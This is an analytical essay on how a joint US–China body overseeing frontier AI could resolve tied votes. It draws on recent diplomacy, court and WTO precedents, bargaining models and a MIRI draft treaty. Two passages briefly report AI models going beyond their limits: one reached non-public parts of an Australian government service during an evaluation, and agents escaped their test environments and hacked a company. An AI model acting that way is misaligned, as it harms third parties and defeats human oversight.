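# How an equal-seat US–China AI body could break ties

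## US–China AI talks and the problem of two equal votes

An equal-seat body is a commission in which two governments have the same number of votes. If the United States and China ever oversee frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) through a joint institution, it will probably take this form, since neither government is likely to join a body in which the other has more votes. Every disagreement between them would then be a tie. Unless the founders write a rule for ties in advance, the body can act only when the two governments already agree.

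As of December 2026, no equal-seat US–China AI body exists. The two governments have a dialogue on AI and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting incidents. People outside government have drafted a superintelligence agreement and proposed a joint US–China laboratory.

### What the governments have agreed on AI

The first official US–China session on AI took place in September 2026, during the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, where he and Donald Trump gave the talks two different names. The Chinese list of results, which the state news agency Xinhua published as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits,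 and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the Chinese one, is nearly identical but refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". Trump dislikes the term "AI" and prefers "super intelligence".

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list those work areas, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. As of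 17 November, the public statements also left out who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, and what the receiving government should do after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. Accounts of what the meeting added differ. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI that stays under human control, but it does not mention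 the military understanding. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said that he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

The Shenzhen summit produced a shared sentiment about human control, which one side publicly extends to weapons. The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not for AI in particular. The governments had promised another AI exchange for November, but two days before the summit they had not announced a date, and the Chinese readout does not mention the exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The business left over from Shenzhen seems to be mostly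 trade. According to AsiaOne, the tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce are left to the Miami meeting.

The US and China do not yet make any joint decisions through these arrangements. Officials exchange views in a dialogue and send warnings over a channel, but they do not vote in either, so ties cannot occur. Each government still makes its own AI policy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, for example, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on its own authority.

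### The Board of Trade

The nearest thing to a working two-government body is in trade. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi established a US–China Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that the Board of Trade would let the two governments "manage bilateral trade across non-sensitive goods", while China's commerce ministry said the body "will discuss issues such as tariff reductions". Wendy Cutler, a former acting deputy US Trade Representative, compares the two phrases in *How the US and China can ensure their board of trade* (2026). She does not think they contradict each other, but she finds both vague and expects this to cause trouble. The difference matters here because a body that manages something needs a way to reach decisions, while a body that only discusses things can do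 without one.

Little is known about how the Board makes decisions. In late July a Chinese commerce official said the two sides were still discussing its "structure, functions and operating model", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. maintain close communication on board of trade arrangements* (2026). The Chinese announcements in September and November gave dates and dollar figures but no procedure for resolving disagreements. The best clue comes from The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026), which says the two sides will use the Board to make "joint recommendations" on tariffs for up to $30 billion of goods each way. Both sides would have to agree to a joint recommendation, and each government would then decide whether to act on it. If that phrase is accurate, the Board works by consensus and makes no recommendation when the two sides disagree.

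The US-China Business Council, an American lobby of 270 companies, would like something stronger. In August its *USCBC Comment on the US-China Board of Trade* (2026) asked for quarterly ministerial meetings, permanent technical working groups, and an "expedited dispute resolution process" to catch customs, licensing and permit problems before they grow into trade disputes. The comment does not address whose position would prevail if the ministers disagreed.

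The results so far are modest. The White House announced in September that the Board had begun operating. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agricultural working group to hold first meeting soon* (2026) reports that the Board first met on 13 November, by video link. An agricultural working group met in Beijing on 23–24 November. Trump credits the Board with bringing "greater balance" to the trade relationship. But the two sides had not finalised the tariff cuts by the Shenzhen summit, and US officials had said beforehand that the trip would bring no Board agreements.

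The Board is an encouraging precedent for AI in one respect, because it shows that the two governments will create a standing two-party body and send officials to it. It is a weak precedent in most others. Its founders limited it to non-sensitive goods, whereas frontier AI is among the most sensitive subjects the two countries deal with. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) gives agricultural products and holiday decorations as examples of what the tariff cuts would cover.

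### Is it too early for decision rules?

No equal-seat US–China AI body exists yet, and *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) makes a good case against designing tie-breaking rules for one. Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI sector at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible right now. He instead recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country works to reduce the risks of its own systems because its own security requires it, regardless of what the other does. Under this approach, the most important decisions happen within each country rather than between the two.

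Talks are still useful in this scheme, and they require neither trust nor a vote. The two sides can share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading a human operator's control. Some of that knowledge also helps a rival build better models, so Sheehan would weigh the two effects. By that test, a country should probably want even its adversary to use a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Talks also let each side judge how well the other understands a risk. American officials don't have to believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take some danger "very seriously", but over several meetings they can usually tell whether the other side has thought about it.

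Sheehan also warns against letting the dialogue become a negotiation in which China offers safety measures in return for looser American chip controls. There is some basis for this concern, since the first AI session took place within the trade consultations.

Sheehan himself concedes that, depending on where the technology goes, safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient", and then "we will need to adapt quickly". That is a reason to plan early, because the Board of Trade suggests these governments adapt slowly. About six months passed between its charter and its first meeting, and its subject was tariffs, where delay costs little besides money. An AI incident could leave only days to respond. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that Washington and Beijing have not yet settled which incidents call for a warning or what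 the side that receives one should do, so one of them could misread a technical failure as an attack. LaRoche's point concerns warnings, but it also applies to decisions, since officials would have to argue about procedure during an emergency if they had not settled it beforehand.

The second reason is that governments can agree on a rule more easily before they know whom it will hurt. Once a particular American training run is under suspicion, Washington can work out which procedure would clear it and Beijing which would condemn it, so they can no longer debate the procedure separately from the run.

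Early planning could also do harm. If American or Chinese officials brought voting rules to a dialogue that has barely begun, they might frighten off the other side and lose the modest exchange that Sheehan thinks achievable. Rules drafted now may also fit badly with the technology in a few years. These are good reasons to keep tie-breakers off the agenda for Miami, but weaker reasons against working out designs on paper, which takes little effort and commits no government to anything. Sheehan's advice is about what the governments should attempt now, so one can accept all of it and still want a design ready for when it is no longer enough.

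### Why two votes never make a majority

With two voters, a majority requires both votes, so majority rule is the same as unanimity. Adding seats equally doesn't change this as long as each delegation votes as its government instructs. If each side has five seats, a majority is six of ten, but a proposal that one government opposes gets at most five votes. Giving the chair a tie-breaking vote would produce decisions, but whichever government held the chair that year would win every disagreement.

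No fixed rule that depends only on the votes can settle a one-to-one split while treating both governments alike and both options alike. Suppose the United States votes for X, China votes for Y, and the rule selects X. Now suppose the two governments swap votes. If the rule treats the governments alike, it must select X again, because each option still has one vote. But swapping the votes has the same effect as swapping the names of the options, so a rule that treats the options alike must now select Y. Since the rule cannot select both, it cannot meet both conditions and settle the split.

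This shows what a solution has to give up. The founders can favour one option, usually the status quo. They can favour one government and make up for it by favouring the other on a different class of decisions. They can bring in something besides the two votes, such as a finding by an expert from a third country, or evidence gathered jointly by specialists from both sides that might change a vote. Or they can give up the fixed rule and draw lots.

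A *deadlock* is a disagreement that the body's voting rule cannot resolve. A *tie-breaker* is a procedure, agreed in advance, that produces a decision in a deadlock. The *default outcome* is what happens if no decision is taken, and every body has one. It can preserve an existing arrangement or end it, as the US–China trade talks show. If the two governments fail to agree on tariff cuts, the present tariffs stay, but unless they agree to extend the tariff truce, it ends on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

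A person or panel asked to break a tie can give a binding or an advisory ruling. The governments must obey a *binding* ruling. An *advisory* ruling only informs their decision and doesn't itself break the tie. The deadlock lasts until one of them changes its vote, though a government that keeps voting against an expert finding may have to explain why.

### Three invented disputes

A tie-breaker that suits one kind of disagreement may be useless for another. The three invented disputes below serve as test cases for each design. All three assume that the two countries have agreed on a *training limit*, an amount of computation above which a training run is banned or needs joint approval. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The limit is 1 unit, meaning 10^27 FLOP.

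The first dispute is about a fact. The United States declares that an American company's training run used 0.8 units. China estimates 1.4. One figure is within the limit and the other is well over it, and at most one of them can be right. It is easy to see how such a gap could arise, because the computation in a run is a product of four numbers:

computation = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time

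If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, achieves 40 percent of that, and runs for 10^7 seconds (about 116 days), then 200,000 chips give a total of 0.8 units and 350,000 give 1.4. China might have estimated the larger number of chips from the site's electricity use, while the United States replies that the other 150,000 were serving customers rather than training. Somebody with access to the company's records could probably find out, but neither the company nor Washington would be keen to show them to Chinese officials.

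The second dispute is about a rule, next year's limit, which is due for renewal. China wants to keep it at 1 unit and the United States wants to raise it to 4. There is no record to inspect. Experts can estimate what a model trained with 4 units might be able to do, but the governments have to judge how much danger to accept for how much benefit, and each will also consider which limit favours its own companies. They can bargain, though, because they could agree on a limit between 1 and 4.

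The third is an emergency. After an incident with a Chinese model, the United States asks China to halt the model within 72 hours, and China refuses. The two sides may disagree about the facts of what the model did and about whether a halt would do more good than harm, and they have very little time to examine either question. Delay favors China, because the model keeps running if the body has reached no decision by the end of the third day and its rules don't provide for that case.

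The roles could be swapped in all three cases. The suspicious run could be Chinese, the United States could defend the lower limit, and the incident could involve an American model. The last is easy to imagine, because OpenAI has said that one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. A government considering a tie-breaker has to ask whether it could accept the result in either role, because it will not know in advance which role it will have.

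## What the two governments refuse to let outsiders decide

Several ways of breaking a tie bring in an outsider, and they work only if both governments accept the outsider's finding. *Outside adjudication* is a ruling on a government's rights or compliance by a court, tribunal or person that the government does not control. The United States and China have each refused it when they believed their security was at stake, but accepted it, sometimes gladly, in other matters. An AI body would need to know whether the two governments would see its disputes as security matters.

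### The United States and the World Court

The International Court of Justice (the World Court) hears disputes between states only if they have consented. States can consent to a single case, or sign a treaty that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court. They can also declare in advance that they will answer any suit from another state that has made the same promise. A state that makes this declaration accepts the Court's *compulsory jurisdiction*. The United States did so in 1946 but excluded, among other things, matters within its domestic jurisdiction "as determined by the United States of America", so Washington would decide for itself which disputes that exception covered.

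On 9 April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for supporting the contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. Expecting the suit, the United States had told the Court three days earlier that its acceptance of jurisdiction would not cover disputes with Central American states for the next two years, even though it had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice before ending that acceptance. In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1984), the judges found by fifteen votes to one that they had jurisdiction, and unanimously that Nicaragua's application was admissible. They held by eleven to five that the two countries' advance declarations were enough to give them jurisdiction. In *Observations on the International Court of Justice's November 26, 1984 Judgment*, Davis Robinson, the State Department's legal adviser,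 identified the five dissenters on that point as American, British, West German, Italian and Japanese.

On 18 January 1985 the United States withdrew from the case. The State Department gave two reasons that would easily apply to AI. It called the conflict in Central America a political problem unsuited to a court, and said that much of its evidence was intelligence, which it would not show to a bench with two judges from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance. On 7 October 1985 the United States gave notice that it was ending its acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction altogether.

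When the United States failed to appear in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986), the judges continued without it. They ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming the contras and mining Nicaragua's harbours, and that it owed reparations. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and never paid. Nicaragua dropped the claim in 1991, after a change of government.

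The 1986 judgment also dealt with a security clause in a 1956 friendship treaty between the United States and Nicaragua, which permitted measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. The judges held that they could review whether a measure really was necessary. They contrasted this clause with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, which permits what a government itself *considers* necessary.

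### Security at the World Trade Organization

Article XXI of the GATT lets a World Trade Organization (WTO) member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in connection with nuclear materials, the arms trade, or war "or other emergency in international relations". The United States holds that the words "it considers" make this a *self-judging security exception*, meaning that each government alone decides whether a matter concerns its security and is therefore exempt.

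In 2018 the first Trump administration put tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, under a US law on imports that threaten national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each challenged the tariffs at the WTO. Four years later, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *WTO panels reject U.S. national security claims for Section 232 tariffs*, the panels ruled that the tariffs broke WTO rules and did not qualify for the national security exception. The panels had decided for themselves whether an emergency existed. NTD, a US-based broadcaster, quotes a finding that the panel was "not persuaded" that the situation the US described was "an emergency in international relations".

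The Biden administration, which had kept its predecessor's tariffs, rejected the reports the same day. A spokesperson for the Office of the US Trade Representative said the United States had held for over 70 years that WTO dispute settlement cannot review issues of national security (USTR 2022). The spokesperson added that the United States "will not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels" and that the tariffs would stay. Republican and Democratic administrations have both defended this position.

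In January 2023 the United States appealed. The WTO's Appellate Body had lacked the judges to hear appeals since 2019 because Washington was blocking appointments. The law firm Wiley explained in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports* that the appeal put the cases on hold indefinitely and ensured that the United States would not have to change its tariffs. Washington also said it would seek an "authoritative interpretation" of the exception, which would let member governments settle its meaning among themselves.

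On paper, the WTO has one of the strongest systems of binding adjudication between states, but one large member disabled it by declining to approve new adjudicators. If both governments have to agree on each new umpire for an AI body, either could do the same.

### China and the South China Sea

The People's Republic of China has never accepted the World Court's compulsory jurisdiction. In 1972, the year after it took over China's seat at the United Nations, it disowned the acceptance that the previous Chinese government had made in 1946. Since the American withdrawal, another state has been able to take either country to the Court only under a particular treaty or with that country's consent to the case.

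China accepted a form of compulsory arbitration in 1996, when it ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The convention lets members exclude certain kinds of dispute, and in August 2006 China made a declaration excluding all of them: disputes over sea boundaries, historic bays and titles, military activities, some law enforcement at sea, and anything the Security Council is dealing with. Britain, France and Russia have made similar declarations.

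The Philippines tested the opt-out in January 2013. It could not ask a tribunal to draw a boundary, so it asked narrower questions, such as whether China's claims to historic rights had any basis in the convention and whether certain reefs counted as islands. China replied that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the real dispute was about sovereignty and boundaries. It refused to appoint an arbitrator or appear, but published a paper setting out its objections. The case went on without China, as the convention allows. In July 2016 the five arbitrators unanimously ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea on Chinese maps. China called the award null and void, and still does not accept or recognise it.

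The exception for military activities partly protected China. The arbitrators declined to rule on a stand-off between Chinese and Philippine vessels at the reef Second Thomas Shoal because they considered it military. But they did rule on China's construction of artificial islands, since Chinese officials had publicly insisted that the work was civilian. A military exception in an AI agreement could give a government that wanted to keep a data centre beyond review a reason to call it military from the start.

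The United States has never joined the convention, but in 2007 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a draft resolution of consent. The resolution contained the same opt-outs and went further, stating that each country has the exclusive right to decide whether its own activities are military and that this decision is not subject to review.

### Mediation in Hong Kong and an AI organisation in Shanghai

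Beijing prefers consultation between the parties to a ruling by a judge, with a mediator if both want one. In May 2025 it launched the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, and more than thirty countries signed the founding convention. A mediator can suggest terms but cannot impose them, and nobody has to take part. The United States has also accepted a deal with China that has no adjudicator. Under the Phase One trade agreement of 2020, the two governments' own officials handle complaints, taking them to higher levels if they remain unresolved.

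Mediation suits ties over future rules much better than ties over past facts. In the invented dispute over next year's training limit, a mediator might find that both sides could accept 2 units, perhaps with extra safety tests. Splitting the difference would make no sense if the question is whether a past run used 0.8 or 1.4 units, because the chips performed a definite number of operations.

China has also founded an international AI organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. A year later, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it is based. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026. The decision, in Beijing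 Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence with no reservation, so China has accepted as written any clause the agreement may have on disputes between members.

The organisation does not look much like an adjudicator, though. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026), a Xinhua report, quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who counted 38 founding members and said that the work would focus on practical cooperation and on building capacity in developing countries. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared the organisation's proposed design with fourteen other AI governance arrangements shortly before the signing. It gave each arrangement one point each for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The Shanghai organisation got one point out of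 five, among the lowest scores. It now has a founding agreement, but its declared principles still stress respect for sovereignty and development, and any sovereign state can join. Little of this suggests that foreigners in Shanghai will rule on what a Chinese laboratory has done.

### What they say about outside control of AI

American officials have consistently rejected global governance of AI. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). He repeated this at a summit in New Delhi the following February (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, also rejected a global framework and offered partnerships among free-market economies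 instead (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Trump told the UN on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

Observers disagree somewhat about how much these statements rule out. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* interprets Kratsios as refusing all international oversight. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the United States was alone in pushing back in 2025 and seemed sceptical even of voluntary compacts. The statements themselves are narrower, since they concern international bodies and central control. An equal-seat body would give Washington half the votes, so it could not be outvoted.

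Trump's conduct supports the narrower reading. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that he made the remark days before meeting Xi, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight. By the end of Xi's visit, the US had agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel. So the administration is willing to make arrangements directly with China. A binding umpire from a third country would be harder for it to accept, because Trump objects to somebody else being in control.

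China's language is much friendlier to international institutions. At the Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke in 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for urgent consensus on the global governance of AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). The next day, in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), he welcomed the UN's new AI dialogue and its independent scientific panel. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

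The two governments differed again in September 2026, at the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the two powers as taking opposite positions.

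But China gives up little control by supporting the UN. It has a veto in the Security Council, the General Assembly can only make recommendations, and neither the dialogue nor the scientific panel rules on whether a government has kept its promises. A better test came on 23 November, when Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to build a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke in the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he backed the UN as the "main channel" for governing technology, opposed violations of other states' sovereignty, and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security",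 but it includes no comment from him on independent oversight.

The two governments disagree a lot about where to discuss AI, but they may be much closer on who should judge their own laboratories, since neither has offered to let anyone else do it.

### Where they do accept outsiders

China has been a fairly ordinary litigant in trade disputes. It lost a WTO case over its export limits on rare earths in 2014 and lifted them the following year. It has also promised to arbitrate in some bilateral trade agreements. The dispute chapter of its agreement with Serbia (China's Ministry of Commerce, *第九章 争端解决*) allows either side to request consultations. If the other side does not reply within 10 days or start talks within 30 days (15 for urgent matters), the complaining side can request an arbitral tribunal.

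Beijing has even asked outsiders to review security claims, but only those made by the United States. It brought one of the steel and aluminium cases and called the 2022 result an "objective and just ruling", according to Third World Network, a research and advocacy group. Three days after that ruling, Beijing filed a WTO complaint against American export controls on advanced chips, an important subject for any AI agreement.

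The United States has a similar record in commercial matters. In October 1985, on the day it gave up the World Court's compulsory jurisdiction, it announced that it and Italy would take a dispute about two American companies, Raytheon and Machlett, to the court. It lost the case in 1989 and accepted the result. Since 1981 it has also taken part in a claims tribunal with Iran, a government it has had no diplomatic relations with for decades. The tribunal has nine arbitrators, three chosen by each government and three from other countries.

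Washington also welcomes WTO panel rulings when it wins. USTR said it was "pleased" after a panel found in August 2023 that China had retaliated illegally against the metal tariffs (USTR 2023), and again that December after the ruling in its case against Türkiye (USTR 2023).

The two governments have also accepted outside scrutiny in areas closer to security. Both admit foreign inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty, and China has let American inspectors examine the work of Chinese audit firms.

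### Principle, defeat or subject matter?

Losing cases does not explain why the two governments exclude some subjects from outside review in advance and leave others in. China made its law-of-the-sea declaration more than six years before the Philippines sued, and Washington was calling security unreviewable long before the steel panels ruled. Both have also lost cases and complied, China over rare earths and the United States over the Italian factory. Losing does seem to decide when a government walks out. The United States argued jurisdiction in The Hague for months in 1984 and left only after losing on it.

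In practice, both governments are readier to have outsiders examine the other side's conduct than their own, and principle explains less of their positions than either would like. Washington sued Iran at the World Court in 1979 over the hostages in the Tehran embassy, which would have been odd if it simply believed that courts should stay out of security crises. An American lawyer could fairly answer that the suit was about diplomatic immunity, and that the 2023 trade ruling against China recognized, in USTR's telling, that the metal tariffs were security measures. China's position is harder to defend, because Beijing wanted the steel panels to examine whether an American security claim was justified but would not let the South China Sea arbitrators do the same with its own objections.

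Whether the two governments let outsiders decide a dispute depends mostly on its subject. When the stakes are mainly money, both will usually let a tribunal decide and accept losing. They refuse when they are defending their own conduct and the case touches military force, territory or intelligence. Steel fits less neatly, since it is an ordinary commodity that Washington declared to be a security matter. That suggests the government under scrutiny can widen the range of subjects it treats as security matters.

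These are only a few cases over forty years, and governments change their minds. Still, a designer should probably assume that both governments would treat a suspicious training run or an order to halt a model as a security matter, and would refuse to be bound by an outsider's ruling on it. Choosing a method for counting FLOP or a format for incident reports looks more like an ordinary technical question, so they might let an outsider decide it.

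### Four questions for any tie-breaker

The record suggests four questions to ask about each design:

1. Is it compulsory, or does each case need fresh consent?
2. Does an outsider judge compliance, or only report facts?
3. What secrets must foreigners see?
4. Can a government remove a matter by calling it national security?

Except under particular treaties, both governments now insist on giving fresh consent in each case at the World Court. A rule like this is easy to agree to, but it gives a veto to whichever side gains from the default outcome. In the hypothetical emergency, China could keep discussing whether to call in a mediator until the 72 hours are over. China's agreement with Serbia shows that it will sometimes accept a procedure the other party can start alone, but that procedure allows 10 days for a first reply, a week longer than the whole emergency.

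A government can save face if outsiders report what happened without judging it. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's scientific panel described in detail in September 2026 how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and hacked another company. The panel could do this without ruling on whether the United States had broken any obligation. A numerical limit makes reporting harder to separate from judging. If the limit is 1 unit and an expert reports that a run used 1.4, the expert has not accused anyone of a breach, but everyone can see that the run exceeded the limit. The government could still dispute what counts as a single run or admit a mistake in its declaration, and it would decide for itself what to do next.

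The need to protect secrets can make a procedure unacceptable even when both governments like its legal form. In 1985 the United States objected to the Court's judges as well as its powers, and the objection to the judges would also apply to an AI umpire whose home country had close ties to Beijing. How much a foreigner needs to see depends on the dispute. Checking the 0.8 figure would require records of which chips did what, which might reveal the company's customers and methods but would not have to include the model itself. A dispute about what a model did in an incident could require access to the model, which is much more sensitive.

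National security may be the hardest of these to design around. A security exception exempts only a small part of what a tariff agreement covers, but it could exempt everything in an agreement on frontier AI. Neither government would be likely to sign without the exception, and letting an outsider review its use would repeat the kind of review Washington rejected in 2022. One possible compromise is to let each government invoke the exception without review, but release the other side from the same duty when it does. If China refused to halt its model on security grounds, the United States could refuse China's next request. This would discourage casual use of the exception without requiring an outsider to judge it, but it would not stop the Chinese model from running.

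## Leaving ties unbroken: consensus rules and default outcomes

The simplest design for an equal-seat body has no tie-breaker, so the default outcome stands whenever the two governments disagree. This *consensus rule* gives each government a veto. Both would probably find it the easiest design to agree to, since it never commits a government to something it opposed. But a deadlock favors the government that prefers the default, so the founders settle many future disputes when they choose what happens if the body makes no decision.

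### How the default decides the training limit

In the invented dispute over next year's training limit, China wants 1 unit and the United States wants 4. Suppose each government's loss equals the distance between the limit it gets and the limit it wants. At a limit of 3, for example, China loses 2 and the United States loses 1. A government will accept any offer that leaves it no worse off than the default would.

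If this year's limit of 1 continues by default, any change would make China worse off, so it rejects every offer and keeps the limit it prefers.

Now suppose the limit lapses to 0 unless both governments renew it, so that all large training runs have to stop. China then loses 1 if there is no deal, and it would lose no more than that under any limit up to 2. If the United States can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can ask for 2 and get it. (China is indifferent at exactly 2, so a careful negotiator would ask for 1.9.)

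Suppose instead that the lapse removes the limit, and count "no limit" as 10. China now loses 9 without a deal. The United States can ask for 4, the limit it likes best, and China will accept because losing 3 is better than losing 9.

The outcome also depends on who makes the offer. If China makes it, China can get a limit of 1 whatever the default, because Washington would lose 3 under that limit and at least 3 under each default.

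| If the governments don't agree | Limits they might settle on | Result if only the US can make an offer | Result if only China can |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit stays at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The limit lapses to 0 | 1 to 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The limit disappears (counted as 10) | 1 to 4 | 4 | 1 |

This is a small version of the *agenda-setter model*, which Romer and Rosenthal built to explain votes on local budgets in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, an official who wants the largest possible budget, such as a school superintendent, proposes one figure to the voters. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback fixed by law. In Oregon, each school district's fallback grew by 6 percent a year from a base related to its 1916 spending. Romer and Rosenthal proved that when the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it further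 never reduces the budget that voters approve and can raise it, because voters who would otherwise have no schools will accept more expensive schools than they would like.

By the same logic, a default of lapsing to 0 lets the United States push the limit up to 2, even though it looks stricter than keeping the limit at 1. This is a problem for anyone who favours the lapse on safety grounds.

The model assumes a single vote and a proposer who knows exactly what the voters want, whereas two governments can exchange offers for months. If large runs stopped, the United States would lose 4 and China would lose 1, so China might refuse 2 and wait for something closer to 1. The default would still fix the range of possible deals, but patience and bargaining skill would determine where in that range the governments settled.

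### The MIRI draft agreement

The fullest plan for a US–China body comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to end in catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft MIRI published in November 2025 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the limit in the invented disputes. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

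An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members and others able to join later. All its "proactive" decisions would require consensus, and a proposed change would fail if the members did not agree. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits, and any council member could veto the body's decisions.

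The Director-General, who heads the technical body, has one power that resembles a tie-breaker. If waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, or the boundary of forbidden research. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it, so one official could temporarily impose a limit that Washington or Beijing opposes.

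It is unclear how effective this power would be. Each government has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, and the draft doesn't specify whether the veto applies during the 30 days. If it does, the emergency change would last only until either government vetoed it. The council also appoints the Director-General to a four-year term and adopts the budget. A government that disliked the Director-General's independence could refuse to agree on a successor, much as Washington did with the WTO's appeal judges, and the draft's article on the council doesn't provide for a vacancy.

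For individual training runs, by contrast, a disagreement would stop the run by default. Inspectors from both countries would be present at the facility, and a run above 10^22 FLOP could start only after they approved it in writing. Either side's inspectors could withhold approval or demand changes. This default is cautious, but it also lets each country delay the other's companies for commercial reasons. Fear of retaliation would probably restrain both countries somewhat.

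MIRI's earlier version has the opposite default. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a run counts as approved if the international agency doesn't respond within 30 days. But the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, so it can still hold up a run.

The limits themselves don't lapse under the November draft, so the invented dispute over next year's limit would end as in the first row of the table. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. The same veto would also prevent any tightening from lasting more than a month.

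A fixed limit would also allow more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year, as researchers find more efficient methods. If that continued, after about 15 months a limit of 1 unit would allow models as capable as those that needed 4 units at the start. The United States would then get the capability it wanted without the limit being raised. To prevent this, the draft would ban most research that makes training more efficient, but the governments would also have to agree on what the ban covers. A government that wanted the limit to keep its original effect would need it to fall automatically each year unless both sides decided otherwise.

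### When the accused government has a vote

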